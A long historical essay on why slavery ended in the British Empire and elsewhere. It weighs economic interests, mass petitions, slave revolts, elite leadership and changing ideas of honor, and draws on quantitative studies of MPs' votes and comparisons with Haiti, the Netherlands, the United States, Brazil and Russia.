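A petition from Manchester, signed by 2,348 people in 1806, gives some idea of who was involved. Local historians matched 281 of the names to occupations in trade directories. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43 signatures, followed by textile workers (42) and merchants (23). Figueroa and Fouka calculate that 7.8 percent of the city's manufacturers signed, against 0.5 percent of its textile workers. Manufacturers also tended to sign earlier, on page 3 on average, and people in other known occupations on page 5.

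The difference between manufacturers and workers is probably exaggerated. Trade directories were more likely to list a factory owner than one of his spinners, so many of the two thousand unidentified signers may have been workers. The early signatures could also reflect social rank, since organizers often wanted respected people at the top of a petition. But the same pattern appears in other records. Among 3,463 prominent men of the period, manufacturers were more likely than other groups except Quakers to join the abolition society founded in 1787, and they gave it the most money.

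### How MPs voted in 1833

By 1833 the government had its own plan for ending slavery, and MPs were arguing about its terms. Figueroa and Fouka count an MP as antislavery if he voted at least once for low compensation to slave owners and a shorter apprenticeship for the people freed. About 38 percent of MPs qualified. MPs with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely to qualify than others, or 27 points after allowing for party, religion, education, social class and the character of the constituency. MPs who owned slaves were 21 points less likely to qualify.

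The next table compares four groups. The last column shows how much each group's chance of an antislavery vote differed from that of otherwise similar MPs.

| Group of MPs | Share with ties to slave ownership | Difference in antislavery voting |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 30% | 2 points lower |
| Gentry | 15% | 1 point lower |
| Nobility | about 8% | 10 points lower |
| Manufacturers | 4% (one man) | 27 points higher |

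Only the result for manufacturers is clearly different from zero, but the order of the results is hard to explain by income from slavery alone. If only income mattered, merchants should have opposed abolition more than nobles did. Figueroa and Fouka attribute the difference to values. They counted words in parliamentary speeches using a modern psychological dictionary and found that manufacturers used more words about harm and fairness, while nobles used more about loyalty and authority. The pattern held when they left out debates about slavery.

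This part of the evidence is fairly weak. The difference in manufacturers' language was very small, and it was no longer statistically significant when Figueroa and Fouka compared speeches within the same debate. Only 25 of the 546 MPs in the main analysis were manufacturers, so even the difference between their ties to slave ownership and those of other MPs could easily be due to chance.

The votes do allow a direct test of Williams's claim that manufacturers attacked slavery to break colonial monopolies. Manufacturers were more likely than other MPs to support free trade (24 percent versus 8 percent). But controlling for MPs' views on free trade and the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, barely changed the effect of industrial interests, from 27.1 points to 26.6. Free trade and antislavery could also conflict. The Sugar Act of 1846 opened the British market to foreign cane sugar,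 and according to *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*, opponents warned that this would increase demand for slave-grown sugar. Palen (2015), in *Free-Trade Ideology and Transatlantic Abolitionism*, describes the relationship between the two causes as contested.

Pressure from voters does not seem to fully explain how manufacturers in Parliament voted on slavery. The number of antislavery petitions from a constituency did not predict how its MP voted, and neither did whether he had faced an opponent at the election. Local industry had some influence, since MPs from coal-mining areas were more likely to vote against slavery, but an MP's own industrial interests still mattered after allowing for it. Comparing constituencies would not reveal the effect of a national campaign that put pressure on every MP at once.

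### Which economic claim survives?

Economic gain does not explain Britain's abolition of slavery well. The slave trade was thriving when Britain gave it up in 1807, and the country lost business as a result. In 1833, MPs' views on free trade did not explain their votes on abolition. The planters Leon-Ablan describes are an important exception, but they stood to gain from abolition because sugar was worth protecting.

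The claim that industrialization gave power to people with little to lose from abolition has better support. The petitions are the best evidence for it, because two different measures of industry give similar results. But 72 percent of the manufacturers who signed the Manchester petition worked in textiles, and cotton manufacturers depended on slaves in the United States. The end of slavery everywhere would have hurt them considerably, even though they had little to lose from abolition in the British Caribbean.

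Manufacturers held 25 of the more than 600 seats in the House of Commons, so most of the pressure had to come from outside Parliament. This version of the economic explanation therefore still depends on contest.

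## Did petitions and slave revolts force Parliament to act?

In 1783 Quakers sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade. The Commons dismissed it out of hand, according to *Ending the Slave Trade* (Morgan 2010). In 1792 the Commons voted by a large majority to end the trade.

At the stage of first dissent, contest from below was the main driver. The people who put the question back before Parliament were mostly outsiders. Olaudah Equiano, a writer and former slave, told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the Zong, a ship whose crew had thrown 133 Africans overboard to claim the insurance. In 1787 Sharp, Clarkson and ten others founded a London committee to campaign against the trade. Nine of the twelve were Quakers, who could not sit as MPs because they refused to swear the necessary oath. Clarkson toured the country to collect evidence and set up local committees, while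 Wilberforce put the case in Parliament. The Plymouth committee, formed after one of Clarkson's visits, drew the first version of the Brookes diagram.

### The petitions and the boycott

Routine clear-outs and a fire in 1834 destroyed nearly all the original petitions, so the totals below are approximate.

| Year | Petitions to Parliament | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1783 | One, from Quakers | The Commons dismisses it |
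| 1788 | About 100, with at least 60,000 signatures | Parliament opens an inquiry and limits how many slaves a ship may carry |
| 1792 | 519, with about 400,000 signatures | The Commons votes for gradual abolition; the Lords do not agree |
| 1806–07 | Only a few | Two acts end the British slave trade |
| 1814 | About 750,000 signatures, against the revival of the French trade | Ministers press other powers to condemn the trade |
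| 1823–24 | Several hundred | The government promises better treatment of slaves |
| 1830–31 | More than 5,000 | No emancipation act; Parliament is occupied with electoral reform |
| 1833 | About 5,000, with some 1.3 million signatures | Parliament votes to end slavery |

The figure of 400,000 for 1792 comes from Oldfield's *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (1998). Most of the signers could not vote. *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* (2020) explains that every British subject, whatever their rank, had the formal right to petition.

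Campaigners also asked people to stop eating sugar grown by slaves. The pamphleteer William Fox calculated in 1791 that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one African from slavery or death by giving it up for 21 months. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people joined the boycott. It gave women a way to take part when few of them signed petitions. The boycott probably did the planters little financial harm, since the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue reduced the supply of sugar and raised its price.

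The organizers of petitions were more prosperous than the people who signed them. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* traces the men who signed formal requests asking the mayor of Plymouth for antislavery meetings. Lawyers supplied nearly a quarter of the names on the largest request, in 1826. The chairman of the first Plymouth committee was a banker who later became an MP. One local organizer advised a colleague to hold a private meeting first, to draft the resolutions and decide who would say what in public. Men like these were hardly outsiders in their own towns, though most had no say in national policy. Contest from below therefore produced the mass support, but with considerable help from local elites.

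### Why the petitions of 1792 failed

The 1792 petitions came close to succeeding. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, persuaded the Commons to make abolition gradual, and MPs then voted to end the slave trade in 1796. Morgan cites a report from the time that the main planters' and merchants' society would have accepted the vote if the date had been 1800. If the report was accurate, public pressure had brought the campaign's best-organized opponents close to giving in.

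The House of Lords never approved the plan. Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, and the violence in France and Saint-Domingue made any popular movement for liberty look dangerous. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* points out that mass support could now hurt a cause by frightening the government. Parliament restricted public meetings, and the petitioning stopped.

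The delay was disastrous for the people traders continued to buy. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, counts more than 2,000 further British slaving voyages from 1793, which carried over 583,000 Africans, almost a fifth of everyone British ships had carried since 1628. Historians still dispute whether Dundas meant to delay abolition or to save what he could of it.

In 1792, a large movement won over the elected House and still lost. This counts against a simple version of the contest explanation, in which more signatures bring more reform, because the campaign had far more public activity behind it in 1792 than in 1807, when abolition passed.

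### The quiet campaign of 1806 and 1807

By 1805 abolition bills had failed eleven times in fifteen years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. The abolitionists then changed their approach, and in 1806 the government introduced a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies and to territory captured in the war. Ministers could defend the bill as a war measure because the trade had been strengthening Britain's commercial rivals, including colonies Britain might have to hand back when peace came. The act's 110-word title, given in full in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Parliamentary bills relating to the abolition of the slave trade*, does not mention humanity or justice.

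Few MPs who supported the slave trade seem to have realized how much of it depended on these customers, about three-quarters by Morgan's estimate. Wilberforce and his allies deliberately paid the bill little attention in its early stages, and their opponents understood it only at the third reading. It passed that reading by 35 votes to 13 in the Commons and 43 to 18 in the Lords.

Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, finds no evidence that public opinion affected the bill's passage. According to the London committee's minutes, which Jones used, the committee did not meet between July 1805 and March 1806. It then asked selected supporters to write to their MPs separately and to avoid public meetings, and it wanted the letters to look spontaneous. Jones argues that a public campaign would have done harm by alerting the West Indian interest.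 UK Parliament describes the bill as a focus of renewed petitioning, and there was some that year, including the petition from Manchester, but very little compared with 1792.

The deception was only partial. According to History Home, Lord Grenville, the prime minister, told the Lords during the third reading that he would be delighted to see the whole trade abolished, so anyone listening could have guessed that an attempt at full abolition would follow.

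In 1807 Grenville introduced the main bill himself in the Lords, where the 1792 plan had failed. The peers approved the bill by 100 to 34. The committee rented a house in Downing Street to lobby MPs before the Commons vote. Voters had some influence too. Jones notes that slavery came up in several contests in the general election of late 1806, and that two MPs said they supported abolition out of duty to the people who had elected them. In Liverpool, by contrast, William Roscoe won a seat without mentioning the slave trade in his election handbill. When he came home after voting to abolish it, angry sailors attacked his carriage.

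Elite leadership therefore explains the legal change of 1807 better than popular pressure does. Grenville and his colleagues chose the wartime argument, the timing and the order of the votes. Several leading politicians had favored abolition since the 1780s, so they did not need petitions to persuade them. But ministers had ignored the slave trade for generations before anyone organized against it, and the earlier agitation had made abolition a policy that a government could take up and expect to be popular.

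People quickly accepted abolition once the law had passed. At another general election a few months later, both parties claimed credit for it, and in Yorkshire two candidates from slave-owning families tried to distance themselves from slavery. In 1814, when Britain seemed ready to let France resume its slave trade, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against this. Huzzey calls this abolitionism at its safest, since even Caribbean slave owners could object to foreigners importing slaves. The law itself had more to do with this stage than contest from below did, because it made abolition a source of national pride.

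### The campaign against slavery itself

Ending the trade had not freed anyone already enslaved in the colonies. In 1823 abolitionists founded a new national society to improve the slaves' conditions and abolish slavery gradually. The government adopted a policy of improvement but left much of it to the colonial authorities, who largely ignored it. In 1830 the abolitionists gave up on this approach and began to demand full emancipation.

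Petitions now arrived in bulk. Hansard's *Colonial Slavery* records that the MP Henry Brougham presented 355 of them together in November 1830, including 283 from Yorkshire, without reading them to the House. Much of the organizing had moved into Methodist and other Protestant chapels outside the Church of England. An analysis from July 1833, reproduced by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, put the average antislavery petition at 263 signatures, close to the average for a petition from a single congregation. The Liberator's *Anti-Slavery Petitions in England*, an American report from August 1833, describes a far larger petition with the names of 179,000 women.

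Campaigners also used elections more systematically than before. They sent paid lecturers around the country, asked candidates to promise to vote for abolition, and published the names of those who agreed. These pledges let voters reward or punish individual candidates, which a petition could not do.

### Three revolts

Enslaved people had been resisting all along. The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* counts about 70 planned rebellions in British colonies between 1649 and 1833. But Morgan points out that there were no slave rebellions in the British West Indies in the 1780s, when the British abolition movement took hold. The Dutch probably faced the fiercest slave resistance of any colonial power, yet no strong abolition movement developed in the Netherlands.

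Revolts could have more effect once people in Britain were ready to use them. The campaign in Britain also influenced slaves, who heard about it from their owners' conversations. An MP who owned West Indian plantations told the Commons in 1788 that slaves in Grenada were already invoking Wilberforce's name.

According to Høgsbjerg's *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823*, some 4,000 people rose up in Barbados in 1816. Many believed local planters were withholding freedom that London had granted. Troops and militia crushed the revolt within days, and the authorities killed or executed at least 200 people. The revolt set back the abolitionists in London. Planters blamed it on Wilberforce's proposal for a compulsory register of slaves, and he postponed the proposal.

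A similar rumor spread in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, after the government announced its policy of improvement. The revolt there began in August 1823 and involved perhaps 10,000 people. Soldiers killed many of the rebels, and courts sentenced others to death. The courts also condemned John Smith, a white English missionary, for encouraging the rebels, and he died in prison. At first the government became more cautious. But Smith's death outraged British churchgoers, some of whom had paid little attention to the deaths of slaves.

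The largest revolt started in Jamaica just after Christmas 1831. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher, had organized a refusal to work without pay. A fire on a hilltop estate was the signal, and the rising spread across the northwest of the island. By some estimates, as many as 60,000 people took part. The rebels mostly burned buildings and crops, and killed about 14 white people. Soldiers and militia killed around 200 slaves, and the courts executed more than 300. White colonists also wrecked Baptist and Methodist chapels, and missionaries sailed to Britain, where they told packed meetings and parliamentary committees what had happened.

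The Jamaican revolt probably had the greatest effect because it came when the British campaign was already demanding emancipation. It also made delay look dangerous. Henry Taylor, a Colonial Office official who worked on emancipation, later wrote that the revolt failed in its immediate aim but was indirectly fatal to slavery.

### Did the revolts change votes?

In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, Leon-Ablan (2024) argues that owners whose slaves had lost value because of the revolts pressed their MPs to accept abolition in return for compensation. The paper is an unfinished draft from October 2024, so its estimates may change.

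Leon-Ablan compared 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales, treating a constituency as more exposed to the revolts if more of its residents owned slaves in colonies that had a large revolt between 1823 and 1832. The final bill passed its second reading unopposed, so Leon-Ablan used seven earlier votes on its terms and counted a constituency as supporting abolition if at least one of its MPs voted with the abolitionists in any of them.

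More exposed constituencies were more likely to qualify. The size of the effect comes from a simple multiplication:

0.137 × 1.62 × 192 ≈ 43 votes

Here 0.137 is the estimated increase in the probability of support for each unit of exposure, measured on a logarithmic scale; 1.62 is the average exposure this total implies; and 192 is the number of constituencies. Using the median exposure instead gives 37 votes. The range of 37 to 43 therefore reflects the choice between average and median exposure. The statistical uncertainty is much greater, since Leon-Ablan's standard error implies a conventional margin of about 5 to 80 votes.

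Several checks support the result. Exposed constituencies were no more likely to have a candidate who had pledged to support abolition, which suggests that they were not already more hostile to slavery. The pattern also held when Leon-Ablan counted only owners in the four Jamaican parishes that the revolt of 1831–32 had affected. Ownership in Barbados, which had no revolt in these years, had no clear effect.

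The result for St Vincent is less reassuring. The colony had no large revolt in the period either, but its estimated effect (0.17) is about as big as those for Jamaica (0.15) and Guiana (0.19). The main difference is that it is less precise. The evidence on prices is also limited. Jamaican slave prices fell after a smaller revolt in 1823–24, as the theory predicts, but the series ends in 1827, before the great revolt.

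A bigger problem is that two of the seven votes were on measures that owners hoping to sell out on good terms had strong reason to oppose. One would have cut their compensation from £20 million to £15 million, and the other would have made them pay wages to the people they had enslaved. If exposure to revolts made MPs vote for these measures, fear of further violence or sympathy with its victims may explain it better than the owners' finances do. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that revolts moved Parliament, but weak evidence of how they did so.

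Leon-Ablan's figures also offer some evidence that the British campaign worked. Of the 77 MPs who had pledged to support abolition, 60 percent voted with the abolitionists at least once, compared with 26 percent of the 243 who had not pledged. Some of the difference must arise because committed abolitionists were more willing to sign a pledge. Still, it qualifies Figueroa and Fouka's finding that petitions from a constituency did not predict its MP's vote. Campaigners may have achieved more by influencing who was elected than by petitioning sitting MPs.

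### Reform, compensation and apprenticeship

The MPs who ended slavery were the first elected under the Reform Act of 1832. The act abolished 56 small boroughs, some of which rich men with West Indian interests had used to buy their way into the Commons, and gave seats to industrial towns where abolitionism was strong. In 1830, Brougham had warned that if his reform motion failed, petitions for parliamentary reform would outnumber even those against slavery.

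Leon-Ablan finds that constituencies which gained more voters were not clearly more likely to support abolition. But the sample leaves out the boroughs that the Reform Act eliminated, so this result cannot show how much their removal helped. An unreformed Parliament had ended the slave trade and might eventually have ended slavery too, but that vote would have been harder to win because emancipation took away property that owners already had. The Reform Act was probably necessary for abolition to happen as early as 1833, but less clearly necessary for it to happen at all.

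Even the reformed Commons would not free the slaves without paying their owners. The abolitionist leader Thomas Fowell Buxton had conceded by 1823 that owners should be compensated. Ministers first offered them a loan of £15 million, then gave them £20 million, about 5 percent of Britain's national income. Owners received roughly £25 for each of the 800,000 people freed, while the freed people received nothing. The Marquess of Chandos, chairman of the West India lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 slaves in Jamaica.

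Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery, and quotes Wilberforce on his deathbed thanking God that England was willing to spend the money. Paying made it easier for owners in Parliament to give way and for colonial governments to cooperate, but it is less certain that the price had to be so high. Buxton proposed holding back half the money until the colonists had cooperated fully, and lost by 277 votes to 142. The proposal to require wages lost by 324 to 42.

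Apprenticeship was the other concession to slave owners. The government first wanted freed people to keep working for their former owners for twelve years. After abolitionists objected, the final act reduced this to six years for field workers and four for others. Apprentices had to work up to 45 hours a week without pay, so in practice their labor helped compensate their former owners for emancipation.

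The petitions, the pledges and the Jamaican revolt best explain why the government acted in 1833, after a decade of promising to improve the conditions of enslaved people. The slave owners' influence in bargaining over the law explains why its terms were so generous to them.

Contest later changed one of those terms, apprenticeship. Freed people protested against it from the day it began, and abolitionists in Britain started petitioning again. The government refused to end it early, but the colonial assemblies gave way and abolished it in August 1838, two years ahead of schedule for field workers. They had reason to fear what would happen if domestic servants went free that summer and the much larger number of field workers did not.

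## Would slavery have ended without a mass movement?

In Britain, petitions, slave revolts and electoral reform all put pressure on the government within a few years of each other, so we cannot tell from British history alone whether slavery would have ended without any one of them. Other countries ended it with weaker movements or none. The table covers the main cases outside the British Empire. It includes Russian serfdom, under which nobles could buy, sell and flog peasants, because Russia freed its serfs without a mass campaign.

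| Place and date | Decisive actors | Outside pressure | Terms for the freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue (Haiti), 1793–1804 | Slaves who rose in 1791 and the army they formed | War between France, Britain and Spain | Freedom, but forced plantation labor into the 1830s |
| French Caribbean, 1794 | The revolutionary government, after the revolt in Saint-Domingue | Risk of losing the colonies to Britain | Freedom with forced labor, until Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 |
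| French colonies, 1848 | A new revolutionary government; rebels in Martinique | British example | Citizenship, with some forced labor; compensation for owners |
| Danish West Indies, 1848 | Rebels on St Croix; the governor | Emancipation on nearby islands | Freedom, then compulsory yearly labor contracts |
| Russia, 1861 | Tsar Alexander II and his officials | Defeat in the Crimean War | Freedom, and land that peasants had to pay for over 49 years |
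| Dutch Caribbean and Suriname, 1863 | Ministers and parliament | British lobbying and example | Ten years of compulsory labor in Suriname; compensation for owners |
| United States, 1865 | Lincoln, Congress, the Union army and escaping slaves | Little | Freedom, then citizenship in 1868; almost no compensation for owners |
| Brazil, 1888 | Runaway slaves, abolitionists, parliament and Princess Isabel | The British navy's earlier attack on the slave trade | Freedom at once; no compensation for owners |

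### Mass movements and elite ones

*‘Holland as a Little England’?* (Janse 2015) describes and disputes Drescher's division of antislavery movements into two types. In Drescher's account, campaigners in Britain and the United States recruited widely and used public pressure to demand immediate and total abolition. On the European continent, small groups of notables asked for gradual abolition and preferred to work through the government.

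If Drescher is right, a country could abolish slavery without a mass movement of its own, though perhaps more slowly. The Dutch took thirty years longer than the British to do it. In the winter of 1841–42, two rival Dutch petitions collected 125 and 56 signatures, and women in Rotterdam gathered another 128. In 1855, after a translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had become a bestseller, a women's petition collected only about 750 signatures.

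Janse thinks there was more Dutch protest against slavery than historians have assumed, and that Dutch abolitionists rejected British methods. They feared that mass petitions would make their cause look disreputable. The government said as early as 1842 that abolition was inevitable, but it couldn't afford to compensate slave owners until the 1850s, when profits from forced labor in the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) provided the money. Elite leadership and state finances therefore explain the Dutch abolition law better than contest from below does.

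The Dutch case also shows why comparing dates can mislead. Many plantations in Suriname, the main Dutch slave colony, were struggling, and their owners mostly hoped for generous compensation instead of fighting abolition. Janse suggests that Dutch abolitionists stayed moderate partly because they had no well-organized opponents. If large movements tended to grow where slaveholders were strongest, comparing dates would make them look less effective than they were. The United States had one of the world's largest antislavery movements but abolished slavery two years after the Netherlands. It also had about four million slaves, while the Dutch colonies in the Americas had fewer than 50,000.

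A large movement did not guarantee good terms either. Britain had the largest, but it abolished slavery with compensation for owners and an apprenticeship for the formerly enslaved. Brazil abolished slavery without compensation or apprenticeship, though its movement was smaller and came later.

### Revolts in the French and Danish colonies

Haiti is the clearest case of abolition without a mass movement among free people. When slaves in Saint-Domingue rose in August 1791, France's main antislavery society was a small circle of notables. The society failed to get the slave trade onto the National Assembly's agenda, and the authorities banned the society in 1793 (Bader-Zaar 2010, *Abolitionism in the Atlantic World*). By then France was at war with Britain and Spain, and French officials in the colony needed the rebels as soldiers, so they declared the slaves free. The government in Paris extended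 emancipation to its other Caribbean colonies in 1794. History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution* criticizes British, French and American historians for still giving these slaves too little credit for their own liberation.

When Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, military strength decided who stayed free. On Guadeloupe, French troops crushed the former slaves who resisted, and slavery continued until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, the former slaves had a much larger army, and yellow fever killed many of the French soldiers. The colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. The 1794 decree abolishing slavery had covered both colonies, so the law by itself gave little protection. In 1825 France sent warships to demand compensation for its former colonists, and Haiti paid heavily.

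By the 1840s France had a bigger antislavery campaign, with petitions from workers and women. Drescher thinks that popular pressure would have ended French slavery even without the revolution of 1848. Janse is more doubtful, since slavery never became a truly popular issue in France. After the revolution, the new government put the abolitionist Victor Schoelcher in charge of ending slavery. According to *The spirit of the age is on our side*, its decree of 27 April freed about 250,000 people. *Slavery and the Revolutionary Histories of 1848* (Age of Revolutions, 2016) describes how slaves in Martinique rose on 20 May, before the decree arrived, and the acting governor declared immediate emancipation.

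Six weeks later, thousands of slaves on the Danish island of St Croix gathered at the fort in Frederiksted and demanded their freedom. The governor, Peter von Scholten, granted it. Denmark had no mass movement, but a royal decree of 1847 had already promised to end slavery after twelve years. The revolt therefore brought freedom forward by about eleven years, but Denmark's elite would probably have ended slavery without the revolt.

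### War in America, flight in Brazil and a decree in Russia

According to Drescher's *The End of Slavery in Anglo-America* (2010), the constitutional pact that kept slavery off the American national agenda still looked unbreakable around 1830. Abolitionists then founded a national society, flooded Congress with petitions and ran candidates for president. They faced far more violence than British abolitionists did. In 1835 a Boston mob nearly lynched William Lloyd Garrison, a leading abolitionist editor.

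Abolitionists never persuaded most Northern voters to support immediate abolition. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of new territories, and Southern states responded by leaving the Union. Hundreds of thousands of slaves escaped to Union lines during the war that followed. In December 1862, a month before he declared slaves in rebel territory free, Lincoln was still proposing to pay states that abolished slavery by 1900. American slavery might well have lasted another generation if there had been no war, and it is hard to see why the South would have seceded without decades of agitation over slavery.

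Brazil's antislavery associations first appeared in the 1870s, and a popular campaign followed in the 1880s. In 1887 slaves began leaving the coffee plantations of São Paulo in large numbers, and army officers asked the government not to make them hunt runaways. In May 1888 parliament passed an abolition law within a week, and Princess Isabel signed it while her father, the emperor, was abroad. The princess supported abolition, but in São Paulo the law mostly formalized the freedom that runaways had already taken.

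The contest explanation fits Russia least well. Alexander II freed more than 20 million serfs without an elected parliament or a mass petition campaign. Defeat in the Crimean War had persuaded many officials that serfdom was holding the country back. Still, fear of revolt was part of Alexander's argument for abolition, even though no movement had organized one. He had warned Moscow's nobles in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below.

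### How many separate tests are there?

These cases would be better evidence if each country had decided independently. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem. If ten societies copied a custom from the same neighbor, they are closer to one observation than ten.

Britain had considerable influence on the later abolitions. London campaigners prompted the founding of the French society in 1788 and helped set up its successor in the 1830s. Agents of the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society visited the Netherlands at least eight times between 1840 and 1858. Bader-Zaar finds no abolitionist movement in Spanish Latin America. British pressure led to bans on slave imports there in the 1820s, and gradual abolition often followed.

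British influence could also delay abolition. When the Royal Navy's searches of foreign ships caused outrage in France in the 1840s, French abolitionists had to play down their British connections. A Dutch merchant, Willem de Clercq, went to hear visiting British Quakers in 1840 and felt they were treating the Dutch like heathens in need of a missionary. He never joined the organized movement. Britain's payment to slave owners also encouraged owners elsewhere to hold out for money. In 1855 the secretary of the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society called the payment a "fatal error."

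Haiti was the case most independent of the British campaign. Britain did not inspire the revolution there, and in 1793 it invaded the colony and tried to preserve slavery. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, seven years before campaigners founded the London committee. Russia had its own reasons for freeing its serfs, along with the example of neighbors that had already freed theirs. Denmark is harder to classify. In 1792 it announced that it would end its slave trade from 1803, ahead of Britain, but Danish ministers had been following the debates in London and expected Britain to act soon.

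The Dutch law shows that elites could abolish slavery after a mass movement had succeeded in a powerful neighboring country, but not that they would have done so if no such movement had existed anywhere. Russia is better evidence that a state could end mass bondage without a mass movement, though serfdom differed from plantation slavery and most serfs already farmed land for themselves.

### Could slavery have lasted?

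Britain influenced many later abolitions, so the answer depends heavily on how likely the British movement was. Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that its origins were "deeply contingent", meaning they depended on circumstances that might easily have been different. The quarrel over American independence turned slavery into a charge against political opponents, and opposing slavery then became a way to show one's own virtue.

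Brown told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that starting a movement was the least likely step. Once Britain had a permanent antislavery lobby, the lobby could wait for a favorable government, as it did in 1806 and again after 1832. In Brown's view, neither religion nor the old idea of natural rights was enough to produce a movement. Quakers in Pennsylvania turned against slavery, but in Barbados, where the economy depended on it, Quaker critics were quickly silenced.

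Brown is not entirely consistent about how unlikely abolition was. He told Wiblin that, judging from the eighteenth century, the changes that came in the nineteenth were "very unlikely." In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says only that they were not inevitable and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that without the abolitionist campaign, slavery might have remained legal and widespread to this day. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, by the historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023), notes that Brown emphasizes the unusual moment, while MacAskill emphasizes activists' choices. MacAskill particularly admires Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who staged theatrical protests against slaveholders. MacAskill's emphasis is harder to defend, because other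 people might have taken advantage of the same moment.

The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill neglects revolution, war and the buying out of slave owners. MacAskill's book does not mention Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the former slaves of Saint-Domingue. MacAskill concentrates on the Quakers because slaves had always resisted, so he wants to explain why people who benefited from slavery turned against it. That question is reasonable, but it leaves out a second route to abolition. Haiti's slaves freed themselves without waiting for their owners to turn against slavery, although very few other slave revolts had lasting success.

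The American South is strong evidence against the simple version of the view that industrial growth would have ended slavery anyway, as machines replaced forced labor or free workers proved more productive. Southerners developed an explicit proslavery ideology after the 1820s, in a plainly capitalist economy, according to an article from FEE, a free-market think tank. Slave prices rose sharply in the 1850s, so buyers evidently expected slavery to last. Machines did not take over most cotton picking until after the Second World War. Industrial economies can also use forced labor, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did on a huge scale.

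Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. The Dutch owners in Suriname are a partial exception, since falling profits seem to have made them more willing to sell. Brown also offers Wiblin a better version of the economic argument, though Brown himself is not convinced by it. Economic growth can give political power to people rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves. This fits the evidence on British petitions, and the shift in power could have happened without the American Revolution.

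MacAskill's claim becomes less plausible the longer slavery is supposed to have survived. Slavery could easily have lasted until 1900 in much of the Americas, since even Lincoln's 1862 proposal allowed for that. It could have survived much longer in particular countries. Saudi Arabia abolished it only in 1962, after more than a century of international pressure. But slavery would still be widespread today only if no other movement had succeeded in the past two centuries, even as more people gained the vote, and if wars no longer gave governments reasons to free their enemies' slaves, as they had in Saint-Domingue and the United States.

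## Did changing ideas of honor do what argument could not?

The arguments against slavery were old by the time Britain abolished it. In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Appiah notes a similar delay before dueling ended in Britain and footbinding ended in China. He thinks all three practices died out when they stopped bringing honor and began to bring shame.

### Honor and the duel

In a lecture published as Carnegie Council's *Citizenship Within and Across Nations* (2013), Appiah describes honor as a right to respect under a code that a group shares. The code may require different things of different people. In eighteenth-century England, a gentleman had to accept a challenge to a duel from another gentleman, but he was supposed to answer a challenge from a man of lower rank by beating him with a horsewhip. People can also gain or lose honor through what their family, profession or country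 does.

An honorable person wants to deserve respect as well as receive it. In The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Honor and Moral Revolutions* (2010), Appiah illustrates the difference with Bernie Madoff, the American financier who gave stolen money to charity. Madoff was widely respected until his fraud came out, but he didn't deserve to be.

Appiah's main example of a duel is from 1829, when the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, challenged the Earl of Winchilsea for accusing him in print of dishonesty. Dueling was illegal, the churches condemned it, and the result depended on who was the better or luckier shot. Wellington fired and missed. Winchilsea fired into the air, and his assistant produced an apology. In a bookstore talk, WGBH Forum Network's *How Moral Revolutions Happen*, Appiah suggests that Winchilsea felt he had to face Wellington's shot before apologizing, because an earlier apology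 would have looked like cowardice.

A gentleman could therefore accept every argument against dueling and still fight. If he refused, he would lose the respect of the people whose opinion mattered most to him, even if some of them privately agreed with him.

Dueling had become ridiculous within about twenty years. Appiah (2012), in *The Life of Honor*, gives two main reasons. Power was passing from the aristocracy to businessmen and officials, who disliked aristocratic privileges. Men of lower rank had also begun to fight duels, so dueling no longer showed that a man was a gentleman. Francis Bacon, prosecuting a dueling case in 1614, had predicted that men of high birth would give up dueling once barbers and butchers took it up. In 1859 the politician Richard Cobden recalled that the upper classes came to find dueling "very infamous" after some linen drapers' assistants tried it one Sunday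 morning.

The historian David Brion Davis, who reviewed Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books, doubts that honor was the central cause even of dueling's decline. He thinks the old moral and legal objections gained new force as the class system changed, and that Appiah says too little about where the new idea of honor came from. Dueling is still Appiah's best case, because men dueled to defend their honor and had no reason to continue once dueling made them look foolish. Footbinding and slavery served other purposes too, so a loss of honor might not have been enough to end them.

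### How families gave up footbinding

Footbinding began about a thousand years ago, probably at the Chinese imperial court, and spread to most of the population. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot and bandaged it tightly, which crippled and sometimes killed her. Within a couple of centuries, critics objected to the pain. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish the practice in 1665 and failed.

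Appiah thinks footbinding ended because the literati, the educated class who governed China, came to see it as a national disgrace. Foreign armies had defeated China repeatedly since the 1840s, and missionaries had made bound feet known around the world. In the 1890s the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing exposed the Chinese to so much ridicule as footbinding. Davis replies that Kang's appeal did not prompt the government's 1902 edict against it. He adds that some of Kang's arguments were new, such as the claim that mothers with bound feet had weak children and left China less able to compete with other nations.

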